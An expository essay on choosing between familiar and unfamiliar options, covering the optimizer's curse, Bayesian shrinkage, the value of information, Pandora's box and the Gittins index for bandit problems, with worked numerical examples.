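# The information value of unfamiliar options and optimism in the face of uncertainty

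## Why would anyone prefer the familiar option, and what is the objection?

Optimism in the face of uncertainty is a principle for making repeated choices with incomplete knowledge. In *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) describe it in two steps. The chooser works out which states of the world are plausible given the data so far, then makes the choice that would be best in the most favourable of them. In practice this shifts choices towards unfamiliar options, whose value the chooser knows only roughly, having seen little of them. The usual justification is that trying such an option yields information that improves later choices.

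The statistics of estimation, however, gives a reason to prefer familiar options, whose value the chooser knows precisely from long observation. The arguments for familiar and unfamiliar options both apply when a diner picks a restaurant or a hospital picks a treatment.

### The optimizer's curse

The case for the familiar option starts from the optimizer's curse, which is that the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, imagine three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. No single estimate is biased, but the analyst picks the highest, and so on average expects 0.85 and gets zero. The disappointment grows with the number of options. According to a textbook passage that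 Muehlhauser (2011) quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the disappointment is about two standard deviations when there are thirty options.

Expected disappointment is largest when the options have identical true values. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixed a simulation error in the original figures, shows that it shrinks as the true values move apart. When neighbouring true values differ by one standard deviation of error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

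A short proof in *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) covers the general case. Write $\mu$ for an option's true value and $v$ for its estimate, and let $k$ be the option the analyst picks and $m$ the one that is truly best. Then

$$\mu_k - v_k \;\le\; \mu_k - v_m \;\le\; \mu_m - v_m.$$

The first inequality holds because $k$ had the highest estimate, and the second holds because $m$ has the highest true value. Since the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand term averages zero, so the left-hand term averages zero or less. It averages exactly zero only if the analyst is certain to pick the best option.

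This effect explains disappointment, but it gives a reason to prefer one kind of option to another only when some estimates are noisier than others. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated thirty charitable programmes whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 50 lives for half of the programmes and 200 for the other half. The two halves were equally good on average. Over ten thousand runs, the highest estimate belonged to a poorly measured programme 93% of the time, and that was usually the wrong choice. A donor who chose the programme with the highest estimate from the well-measured half saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest overall, because the estimates in that half were a better guide to which programmes were good.

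### Shrinkage

The remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about an option's value and combine it with a prior belief about what options of that kind are worth. The result is shrinkage: the noisier an estimate, the further it moves towards the prior average. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean $m_0$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and each estimate $v$ equals the true value plus normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Call that error estimate noise. The best estimate after combining the two, the posterior mean, is

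$$\hat\mu = w\,v + (1-w)\,m_0, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2/\tau^2},$$

and the uncertainty that remains, the posterior standard deviation, is $\sigma\tau/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$.

Take a familiar option A and an unfamiliar option B, both drawn from a prior with mean 0 and variance 1.

| | Estimate | Estimate noise | Weight $w$ | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
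| A (familiar) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| B (unfamiliar) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.83 |

B looked better by half a point but is now worse by about a third of a point, only because its estimate deserves less weight.

GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) compares two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second score more. The post borrows a formula from a beer-rating site, which in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. The same formula would give the restaurant with three reviews about 3.97 and the one with 200 about 4.70.

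If the prior is right, choosing the option with the highest posterior mean removes the average disappointment and leads to better choices. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* derives both results from the fact that an option's posterior mean is its average true value given the data. Picking the highest posterior mean therefore gives the highest average true value that the data allow.

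None of this involves a dislike of risk. In a comment under the GiveWell post, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that one should still maximise expected value, and that the mistake is to treat raw estimates as expected values. Ord also noted that the correction raises estimates that start below average. If the raw estimates for A and B had been −1.0 and −1.5, shrinkage would have changed them to −0.80 and −0.46, putting B ahead. The preference for familiar options therefore applies among options that look better than average, though those are normally the ones in contention.

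The weak point of this argument is the prior. The reversal above requires A and B to come from the same pool. If options like B averaged more than about 0.49, B would win. B would also win if their mean were still zero but their true values had a standard deviation above about 1.6, because the result depends on the ratio of error to true spread, as titotal stresses. In the simulations of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), the fully shrunken estimates get worse as the real average effect rises above the one the prior assumes, while the raw estimates get better. GiveWell conceded that the right comparison class for charities is unclear.

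The shape of the prior also matters, mostly for extravagant claims. With the same standard normal prior, an estimate of $X$ with noise of size $X$ has a posterior mean of $X/(X^2+1)$, so above $X=1$ a larger estimate gives a smaller posterior mean. GiveWell used this to dismiss extravagant claims made without evidence. Ord replied that a normal distribution is the wrong model for such cases, and he has a point, because a prior that allows for rare, enormous successes would discount large estimates less. For ordinary comparisons like A against B, the argument for the familiar option seems sound to the extent that one can defend the prior.

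### The objection from information

The comparison above values A and B for a single choice, and B's posterior standard deviation of 0.83 did not affect the ranking. But if the two posteriors are independent, there is about a 36% chance that B is better than A. Someone who follows the greedy rule, always taking the option with the highest current estimate, may never find out whether B is better.

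Trying B once lowers the expected reward by 0.34, the gap between the posterior means, but it may reveal an option that is better on every later occasion. This objection to preferring the familiar option rests on four premises.

Learning about an unfamiliar option is useful only if the choice will recur. A traveller with one evening in town can't use the discovery that a new restaurant is excellent, but someone who has just moved there can use it for years. The horizon is the number of future choices in which the chooser can use what they learned.

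The chooser also has to observe the result. Diners do so immediately, but a donor who funds a programme abroad may never learn what it achieved, and would then make the tenth donation based on the same guess as the first.

Information from a trial is useful to the chooser only if it could change a later choice. Trying B would have no value as a guide to action if A's lead were so large that no plausible result from B could overturn it, or if a contract tied the chooser to A for the whole horizon.

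Finally, the chooser has to be able to abandon B after a bad result. The objection depends on this premise because it limits the loss from a disappointing trial to one round, while a good result brings repeated benefits. Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, formalizes the idea that an agent who can exploit good news and walk away after bad news benefits, on average, from a wider spread in what the next observation might reveal. If the trial can cause an irreversible loss, one that later good choices cannot make up for, abandoning B no longer limits the damage.

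Someone who accepts all four premises can still agree with the shrinkage argument that the best estimate of B is 0.46. The disagreement is over the last step, from "A has the higher posterior mean" to "choose A".

### Bandit problems

The standard model of this situation is the bandit problem, in which a chooser repeatedly picks among options with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option picked. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because the problem resembles a gambler's choice of which machine to play next. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi trace the original motivation to William Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where a doctor must decide which treatment to give the next patient. Herbert Robbins formalised the problem in 1952. His version has $K$ options, each with its own unknown and unchanging distribution of payoffs between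 0 and 1. In each of $n$ rounds, the chooser picks an option and receives an independent draw from its distribution.

The bandit set-up assumes most of the objection's premises. The choice recurs, and the chooser sees the payoff and may switch at any time. Because payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the same options return every round, no single trial can ruin the chooser. Results about bandits apply to real decisions only to the extent that those decisions share these features.

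There are two common ways to score a method. Cumulative regret is the total payoff lost over all rounds compared with always taking the best option. If $\mu^*$ is the best option's average payoff and $\mu_{I_t}$ that of the option chosen in round $t$, then

$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{I_t}\right).$$

If two options have average payoffs of 0.6 and 0.5, choosing the worse one in 30 of 100 rounds gives a cumulative regret of 3. Simple regret is the payoff lost by the final choice alone, $r_n = \mu^* - \mu_{J_n}$, where $J_n$ is the option the chooser settles on after $n$ rounds of trials.

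Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely-Armed and Continuous-Armed Bandits*, illustrate the difference between cumulative and simple regret with two kinds of test. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the test subjects are patients and every wrong treatment counts, so the right measure is cumulative regret. A company testing formulas for a cosmetic cream cares only about the quality of the formula it finally sells, which simple regret measures.

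The two goals conflict. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the smaller the cumulative regret a method guarantees, the larger its worst-case simple regret must be. To keep cumulative regret low, a method has to try inferior options rarely, so it has little data on them when it makes the final choice. Simple regret falls exponentially with the number of rounds if trials are spread evenly, but at best polynomially under methods with the lowest cumulative regret. These results apply to long runs, however, and with few or moderately many rounds, a method built for low cumulative regret can still make the better final choice.

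Many methods for bandit problems compute an index for each option, a score based on that option's data alone, and choose the option with the highest score. The greedy rule uses the posterior mean as its index. Piray splits the index into the posterior mean plus an exploration bonus, the extra amount added to an option's score because trying it is informative. The objection succeeds for A and B if B's bonus exceeds A's by more than 0.34. A also gets a bonus, since its value is not perfectly known.

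Calculating the bonus requires distinguishing three quantities that are all called "uncertainty". Estimate noise (1.5 for B) describes the existing evidence and determines how far to shrink the estimate. The posterior standard deviation (0.83 for B) measures the chooser's remaining uncertainty about the option's value. Outcome noise is the random variation in an option's payoffs, and it limits how much the chooser can learn from one trial. A single trial of B reduces the remaining uncertainty from 0.83 to 0.43 if its payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.5, but only to 0.80 if their standard deviation is 3.

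Noise in an estimate and noise in the outcomes sometimes have the same source. The average of three restaurant reviews is noisy largely because meals and diners vary. But an engineer's forecast for an untried machine can be badly off even if the machine would perform the same every day, in which case a one-day trial would show how well it works.

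## How much is learning about an unfamiliar option worth?

The size of the exploration bonus depends on the horizon, as a small example shows. A familiar option pays 0.6 in every round. An unfamiliar option pays 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, with a fixed but unknown chance of success. The chooser starts with a uniform prior, treating every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the posterior mean of the chance of success is $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$, which is 1/2 before any trial, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure.

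### A four-round example

With one round to play, the unfamiliar option is worth 0.5 and the familiar one 0.6, so the chooser should take the familiar option.

Now suppose there are two rounds and the chooser tries the unfamiliar option first. The trial pays 0.5 on average. After a success the posterior mean is 2/3, so the chooser stays and expects 0.667 in the second round. After a failure it is 1/3, so the chooser switches and gets 0.6. The total is

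$$0.5 + \tfrac12(0.667) + \tfrac12(0.6) = 1.133,$$

which is still less than the 1.2 from taking the familiar option twice.

For longer horizons, we calculate backwards from the last round. With three rounds, a first success leaves two rounds to play. Staying with the unfamiliar option pays 2/3 on average in the next round. A second success would raise the posterior mean to 3/4, so the chooser would stay again. A failure would lower it to 1/2, so the chooser would switch to the familiar option for the last round. The two rounds after a first success are therefore worth $\tfrac23 + \tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34 + \tfrac13(0.6) = 1.367$ on average. After a first failure, the chooser takes the familiar option for both remaining rounds and gets 1.2 on average. Trying the unfamiliar option first is therefore worth $0.5 + \tfrac12(1.367) + \tfrac12(1.2) = 1.783$, just short of the 1.8 from taking the familiar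 option in all three rounds.

With four rounds, a first success leaves three. If a second success follows, the last two rounds are worth $\tfrac34 + \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac45 + \tfrac14(0.6) = 1.5$. If a failure follows, the posterior mean is back at 1/2 with two rounds left, and the familiar option is better (1.2 against 1.1). The three rounds after a first success are then worth $\tfrac23 + \tfrac23(1.5) + \tfrac13(1.2) = 2.067$, and the total is

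$$0.5 + \tfrac12(2.067) + \tfrac12(1.8) = 2.433,$$

which beats 2.4.

| Rounds | Unfamiliar option first | Familiar option throughout | Price of the first trial | Value of what it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.133 | 1.200 | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 1.783 | 1.800 | 0.100 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 2.433 | 2.400 | 0.100 | 0.133 |

The last two columns show why the ranking flips at four rounds. The first trial always gives up an expected 0.1, the gap between 0.6 and 0.5. If it fails, the chooser returns to the familiar option and loses nothing more. A success brings a gain in the later rounds, which is larger when more rounds remain. The expected gain first exceeds 0.1 when three rounds remain after the trial.

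Someone who knew the unfamiliar option's true chance of success would choose it only when that chance was above 0.6, which happens 40% of the time. The chance then averages 0.8, so this person would earn $0.6(0.6) + 0.4(0.8) = 0.68$ per round. Information about the option therefore can't be worth more than 0.08 per round, however long the horizon.

### The value of information

The last column of the table is an instance of a general quantity. The value of information is the expected payoff of choosing after seeing some evidence, minus the expected payoff of choosing without it:

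$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U_a \mid e]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_a].$$

Here $U_a$ is the payoff from option $a$ and $e$ is the observed evidence. In the first term, the chooser picks the best option separately for each possible $e$.

The same formula applies to options A and B from the previous section, whose posterior means were 0.80 and 0.46. Before a trial of B, nobody knows which way the result will move B's posterior mean, but the spread of possible movements follows from the model. Call its standard deviation $s$, and write $d$ for the gap of 0.34 that B has to make up. With normal distributions, seeing one trial of B adds

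$$s\,\big[\varphi(z) - z\,(1-\Phi(z))\big], \qquad z = d/s,$$

to the expected payoff of each later choice, where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. If B's payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.5, one trial cuts the remaining uncertainty about B from 0.83 to 0.43, which makes $s$ about 0.71. The information is then worth about 0.15 per later choice. Trying B costs 0.34, so the trial pays for itself if at least three choices follow. That leaves aside any further experiments and whatever a round with A would have taught. Noisier payoffs would raise the number.

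Trying B means giving up a round of A, so the evidence it provides isn't free. When evidence is free, the value of information can't be negative, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives an example. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. A fair coin decides which urn a marble will come from, and a bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. Someone who bets without knowing the urn has an expected gain of 1. Learning the urn first would let them bet only when it is X, which raises the expected gain to $\tfrac12(3) + \tfrac12(0) = 1.5$.

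For the proof, Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, follows Good's own steps. Let $H_i$ be the hypotheses, $E_k$ the possible results of a free experiment, and $u_{ij}$ the utility of act $j$ if $H_i$ is true. Define

$$f(j,k) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij},$$

which is the part of act $j$'s expected utility that comes from cases where the result is $E_k$. An agent who decides without the experiment has to choose one act for all results and gets $\max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$. An agent who waits can choose the best act for each result and gets $\sum_k \max_j f(j,k)$. The second sum can't be smaller, since the agent who waits is free to choose the same act every time. The two are equal only if some single act is best whatever the experiment shows.

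Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both are correct relative to their evidence. Others had reached the same result earlier. Torsell describes an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson with a closely related argument about repeated bets, and a proof in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

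The theorem is about expectations, so free evidence can still turn out badly in a particular case. For example, someone who learns that the marble will come from urn Y goes from an expected gain of 1 to a gain of 0.

To count as "free", learning must also leave unchanged how much the agent values the outcomes. Bradley and Steele give the example of a friend who offers to reveal the end of a novel you are reading, which could make finishing it less enjoyable. Learning must not affect the events being bet on either, as it would if a buyer's visible interest in a house pushed up the price. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, regards the unqualified conclusion as plainly false for such reasons, and examines what the proof assumes.

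### Can free evidence be unwelcome?

Good's proof also assumes that the agent has one definite probability for each hypothesis. Many people couldn't give one for hypotheses about a very unfamiliar option. Some philosophers therefore represent a rational agent's beliefs by the set of all probability functions that the evidence leaves open. An agent with such imprecise credences may prefer not to learn.

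Bradley and Steele change the urn example to show how. The two urns again hold ten marbles each, ten black and ten white in total, but now nobody knows how the colours are divided between the urns. Whatever the division, the probability of a black marble before the coin toss is 1/2, so the bet's expected value is 1. Once the agent learns that the marble will come from urn X, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because X might hold no black marbles or all ten. The bet's expected value then lies between −1 and 3. Learning that the urn is Y has the same effect. Philosophers call this widening of a sharp probability "dilation".

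Suppose the agent follows the gamma-maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. This agent takes the bet before learning which urn is used but refuses it afterward, because the bet's lowest expected value is then −1 and refusing gives 0. An agent who foresees this values learning at 0 and staying ignorant at 1, so it would pay any price below 1 to avoid hearing how the coin landed.

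Bradley and Steele think it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, but they also think imprecise credences are permissible. They therefore look for a better decision rule than Gamma-maximin, which already has critics on other grounds. Their preferred rule excludes an option only if some alternative is better according to every probability function in the set. They prove that an agent who follows this rule never has to pay to avoid free evidence. This preserves only part of Good's theorem, because the agent is still allowed to pay, but Bradley and Steele note that, given earlier results, no decision rule can do better.

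Another reply is that the agent should make a plan and keep to it. The plan of learning which urn it is and then betting on black either way has an expected value of exactly 1 under every probability function in the set, because the chances of black in the two urns average 1/2. Learning therefore does no harm to an agent who can carry out that plan. The agent in the example loses because they expect to abandon it, which suggests that the problem is their later choice rather than the evidence. A third possibility is to change how imprecise credences respond to evidence so that they never dilate, but Bradley and Steele doubt that this is a promising way to develop the theory.

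The chooser in the following bandit problems has a single prior, so this difficulty doesn't arise. It matters when we apply the results to options so unfamiliar that any single prior would be arbitrary.

### Pandora's box

Gathering evidence usually takes time, effort or money, so the order in which someone gathers it matters. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman posed and solved a model of this problem called Pandora's box. Each of several closed boxes holds a prize. The searcher knows the probabilities of the possible prizes in each box and must pay a fee to open one. The searcher may stop at any time and keep one prize from the boxes already open.

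Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, work through a case with three boxes:

- Box 1 costs 1 to open and contains 14 with probability 1/2, otherwise nothing.
- Box 2 costs 1 to open and contains 18 with probability 1/5, otherwise nothing.
- Box 3 is already open and contains 10.

Opening either box is better on average than taking the 10 immediately, because the 10 remains available after an unlucky draw. Opening box 1 and then stopping gives $\tfrac12(14) + \tfrac12(10) - 1 = 11$ on average, and opening box 2 and then stopping gives 10.6. Without the 10 to fall back on, box 1 would be worth only $7 - 1 = 6$ and box 2 only $3.6 - 1 = 2.6$.

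A searcher who looks one step ahead would therefore open box 1, take the 14 if it is there, and otherwise open box 2. That plan is worth 11.3, slightly less than the 11.4 from opening box 2 first and box 1 only if box 2 is empty.

The two plans produce different prizes only when both boxes are full, which happens one time in ten. The searcher who started with box 1 then leaves with 14, and the one who started with box 2 leaves with 18, so starting with box 2 adds 0.4 to the average prize. It also leads to a second fee more often, which adds 0.3 to the average cost. The one-step calculation misses the net gain of 0.1 because it treats each box as the last one the searcher will open. The loss is small here, but Scully and Terenin cite other cases in which looking one step ahead does arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

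Weitzman's solution gives each closed box an index. For each box, find the sum $g$ that the searcher would need to have in hand for opening the box to be exactly not worth the fee:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v - g,\, 0)\big] = c,$$

where $v$ is the prize and $c$ the fee. For box 1 this means $\tfrac12(14 - g) = 1$, so $g = 12$. For box 2 it means $\tfrac15(18-g) = 1$, so $g = 13$. The best plan is to open the box with the highest index, and to stop when the best prize in hand exceeds the index of every closed box. Here the searcher opens box 2 first.

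Box 2 has a much lower average prize than box 1, but its small chance of a large prize gives it a higher index. The index does not depend on how bad the bad outcome is. If box 2 held −100 instead of nothing four times out of five, its index would still be 13, because the searcher could leave that prize in the box.

### The Gittins index

In a bandit problem, the chooser learns about an option gradually by trying it, and collects a payoff with each try. In the early 1970s, John Gittins and David Jones solved a wide class of these problems, which had seemed unsolvable. Scully and Terenin repeat the mathematician Peter Whittle's story about a well-known colleague who, when asked how he would react to news of a solution, replied that the problem was "not of such a nature that it *can* be solved".

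The solution applies to a chooser who discounts the future geometrically, so a payoff $t$ rounds from now is worth $\beta^t$ times its face value, where the discount factor $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. Katehakis and Derman (1985) point out in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials* that $1-\beta$ can also be read as the chance that the process ends after any given round. With $\beta = 0.75$, the expected number of rounds is $1/(1-\beta) = 4$, as in the example above, but the chooser doesn't know in advance when the process will end.

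To find an option's Gittins index, imagine that the only alternative is a guaranteed payoff of $\lambda$ per round. The chooser may try the uncertain option for as long as it seems worthwhile and then switch to the guaranteed payoff for good. If $\lambda$ is small, it is better to start with the uncertain option, and if $\lambda$ is large, it is better to take the guarantee at once. The Gittins index is the value of $\lambda$ at which the two are equally good. An equivalent formula is

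$$G = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \beta^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\beta^t\right]},$$

where $r_t$ is the payoff in round $t$ and $\tau$ is the round in which the chooser stops. The decision to stop may depend on anything seen so far, but not on the future. The numerator is the expected discounted payoff until stopping, and the denominator is the expected discounted time. The index is thus the highest average payoff per round that the chooser can get from the option by choosing well when to leave it.

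The unfamiliar option with the uniform prior shows how this works. Take $\beta = 0.75$ and a crude stopping rule: leave if the first trial fails, and otherwise stay for ever. The first trial pays 0.5. Half the time the chooser stays on, with a posterior mean of 2/3, for later rounds whose discounted number is $0.75/0.25 = 3$. The ratio is

$$\frac{0.5 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot 3}{1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 3} = \frac{1.5}{2.5} = 0.6.$$

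Even this rule raises the option's average payoff from 0.5 to 0.6, because the chooser spends more time with the option when it is good. If the chooser also leaves after a success followed by a failure, the average rises to about 0.618. The best stopping rule gives 0.6211, which is the index.

Computing the index exactly means solving many small problems like the four-round example. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (Edwards, 2019) describes a method that guesses a value of $\lambda$, then works backwards from a distant round to see whether trying the option is better than taking $\lambda$. Each guess halves the range of possible values. A desktop computer took just over four minutes to find the indices for 5,151 beliefs about a success-or-failure option.

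### Why the highest index is the right choice

The Gittins index theorem states that a chooser who always takes the option with the highest index gets the greatest possible expected discounted payoff. This is surprising because the chooser calculates each index as if no other uncertain option existed. *On the Gittins index for multiarmed bandits* (1992) by Weber gives a proof that needs almost no algebra, and his lecture slides, *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, lay it out.

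If a casino charges a gambler a fee for every round on a machine, the fair charge is the highest fee per round that the gambler would accept to play at least one round, with the right to stop at any time afterwards. At that fee, a gambler who follows the best stopping rule breaks even on average. By definition, the fair charge equals the machine's Gittins index.

If early results are bad, the index falls below the fee and the gambler would rather stop. Suppose the casino then lowers the fee to the new index, which makes it just worthwhile to continue, and never raises the fee again, even if results improve. Weber calls this fee the prevailing charge. It equals the lowest index the machine has had so far.

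Now suppose the gambler can switch between several machines, each with its own prevailing charge. No single machine yields an expected profit at these fees, so the gambler's expected payoffs can't exceed the expected fees, however the gambler switches between machines.

The next step is to find the strategy under which the gambler pays the most in discounted fees. Suppose one machine would charge 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 on successive plays and another 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2. Early payments count for more, so the discounted total is greatest when the largest fees come first: 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7 and so on. Because the charges on each machine never rise, the gambler can pay them in this order by always playing the machine with the highest current charge, which is the same as always playing the machine with the highest index.

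A gambler who does this also breaks even. People lose money on a machine when they leave it during a good run, while its index is above the fee, because they give up the profits that would have offset earlier bad luck. A gambler who follows the index rule never leaves at such a moment, so total payoffs equal total fees. The rule also makes total fees as high as any strategy can. Since payoffs never exceed fees under any strategy, no other strategy can have higher payoffs.

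### The size of the bonus

Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, call the exploration bonus in the Gittins index its learning component. They proved that when two options have the same expected payoff, the one whose value is more uncertain has the larger bonus. Their proof covers success-or-failure payoffs and normally distributed ones.

A table that Gittins published in 1979, for a discount factor of 0.75, gives the actual sizes. Its rows and columns are numbers of successes and failures, which are easy to misread. *Gittins Index*, an online glossary entry that reproduces part of the table, treats them as observed results, so the cell for two successes and one failure would describe an option tried three times. Katehakis and Derman recomputed the values and state that the counts include the prior. A uniform prior counts as one success and one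 failure, so the cell for 1 and 1 describes an option that nobody has tried, and the cell for 2 and 1 describes an option tried once, successfully.

The first three rows below use the 1979 values, and the last two come from Katehakis and Derman's longer table.

| Results so far | Counts with prior | Posterior mean | Gittins index | Exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.6211 | 0.1211 |
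| 1 success, 1 failure | 2, 2 | 0.5 | 0.5760 | 0.0760 |
| 2 successes, 2 failures | 3, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5554 | 0.0554 |
| 9 successes, 9 failures | 10, 10 | 0.5 | 0.519 | 0.019 |
| 99 successes, 99 failures | 100, 100 | 0.5 | 0.502 | 0.002 |

The greedy rule would treat all five as equal. The untried option's Gittins index is high enough to beat a guaranteed 0.6, but one success and one failure bring it below 0.6. The bonus also shrinks faster than the uncertainty. After nine successes and nine failures, the posterior standard deviation has fallen by about 60%, from 0.29 to 0.11, but the bonus has fallen by 84%. This happens because there is less left to learn and each further trial changes the estimate less.

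The bonus is larger for a more patient chooser. In Katehakis and Derman's tables, the untried option's index rises from 0.56 at a discount factor of 0.5 to 0.70 at 0.9. Russo (2019) proved in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* that, for a very patient chooser and normal payoffs, the index approaches a high quantile of the posterior, much like an upper confidence bound.

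With a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus can also reverse a clear difference in means. Weber compares two drugs. Counting the prior, the first has 2 successes and 3 failures and the second has 6 successes and 7 failures, so their posterior means are 0.40 and 0.46. (Weber's slides have 0.43 and 0.47, apparently from adding the prior a second time.) The first drug has a slightly higher index, 0.5163 compared with 0.5156, so the next patient should get it despite its lower estimated success rate.

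### What the theorem requires

Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, list the features of the problem that make such a simple rule optimal. The chooser plays one option at a time and can influence how it develops only by playing it. Options not in play don't change, and the payoff depends only on the option in play. The options must also be independent, so that trying one reveals nothing about the others. Under these conditions, an option passed over now will be the same later, and the chooser can safely consider each option separately.

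The index rule requires far less computation than a direct solution. If each of ten options can be in 100 states of knowledge, a direct solution must consider $100^{10}$ combinations, while the index rule needs only 100 indices per option, or 1,000 in total.

Ordinary choices often break the conditions under which choosing by Gittins index is optimal. A meal at one branch of a restaurant chain is evidence about the other branches, and a restaurant may change its chef while the diner is eating elsewhere. Scully and Terenin describe the optimality result as fragile for such reasons. In Pandora's problem, it fails if the searcher may take a box without opening it. They add that choosing by Gittins index often performs very well even where it is no longer optimal.

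Another, less obvious requirement is geometric discounting. With a fixed number of rounds, trying one option leaves fewer rounds to use what one learns about the others, so the unchosen options do in effect change. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives counterexamples with normally distributed payoffs and notes that the index rule is optimal in full generality only under geometric discounting.

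An exception is the choice between one uncertain option and one whose value is known exactly, where an index rule is optimal for a fixed horizon too. Lattimore credits this result to Bradt and colleagues (1956). The four-round example is such a choice. The guaranteed payoff that would leave the chooser indifferent to the untried option is 0.616 with four rounds left, 0.591 with three, 0.556 with two and 0.5 with one. The familiar option's 0.6 lies between the values for three and four rounds, which is where the ranking flipped. The bonus shrinks as fewer rounds remain and is zero in the last round.

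The theorem guarantees the best average result when possible situations are weighted by the chooser's prior probabilities. If the prior gives too much probability to unfamiliar options being good, the index will be too high, and so will the shrunken estimate.

### Settling for the worse option

Someone who follows the optimal rule may still settle permanently on the worse option. Michael Rothschild proved this in 1974 in "A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing". In his model, a shop can charge one of two prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each. It learns only from its own sales, and experimenting costs it profit. Even if the shop follows the best possible policy, there is a positive probability that it will settle on the less profitable price. Identical shops in identical markets can therefore charge different prices forever because their first few customers behaved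 differently.

The example with the guaranteed 0.6 shows how likely this can be. With a discount factor of 0.75, the unfamiliar option's index is 0.6211, which is above 0.6, so the chooser tries it. If the first trial fails, the index drops to 0.4256 and the chooser switches to the familiar option. The chooser then learns nothing more about the unfamiliar option, so its index stays the same and the chooser never goes back. The same happens after a success followed by a failure, which leaves the index at 0.5760.

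Suppose the unfamiliar option is the better one, with a chance of success above 0.6. Averaged over the prior, it fails on the first trial 20% of the time, and succeeds and then fails another 15% of the time. The optimal chooser therefore abandons a better option within two trials in more than a third of cases. A more patient chooser does only somewhat better. At a discount factor of 0.9, the index after an initial failure is 0.50, which is below 0.6, so the chooser still leaves at once.

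This is not a flaw in the rule, because further trials after a bad start would on average lose more reward than they gained. But the permanent mistakes in this example all favour the familiar option, because a chooser who wrongly leaves the unfamiliar option gets no more evidence about it. One who wrongly stays with it keeps seeing its results and will eventually find out that it yields less than 0.6.

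## Why does acting on the optimistic estimate work when choices repeat?

In the last example, the only permanent mistake was to give up on a good option too early. The same asymmetry appears in bandit problems generally. Further trials correct an overestimate, but a chooser who underestimates an option avoids it and so misses the evidence that would correct the error. Optimism works because it makes lasting underestimates rare, though it also produces more overestimates.

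### Errors that last

Suppose an option succeeds half the time. Someone tries it once, and tries it again only if the first trial succeeds. Half the time the first trial fails, and the recorded average stays at 0. A quarter of the time both trials succeed and the average is 1, and in the remaining quarter it is 0.5. The expected value of the recorded average is therefore 0.375, although every trial had a success rate of 0.5.

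*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that many standard bandit methods produce averages that are too low. An option with a lucky start is tried more, which pulls its average back towards the truth, while one with an unlucky start is tried less, so its average tends to stay too low.

This looks like the reverse of the optimizer's curse, in which the highest estimate tends to be too high. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that both effects can occur in the same data. Sampling the better-looking options more often biases each option's average downward, but picking the best-looking option afterwards biases the estimate for that option upward, so the winner's estimate can be too high or too low on average.

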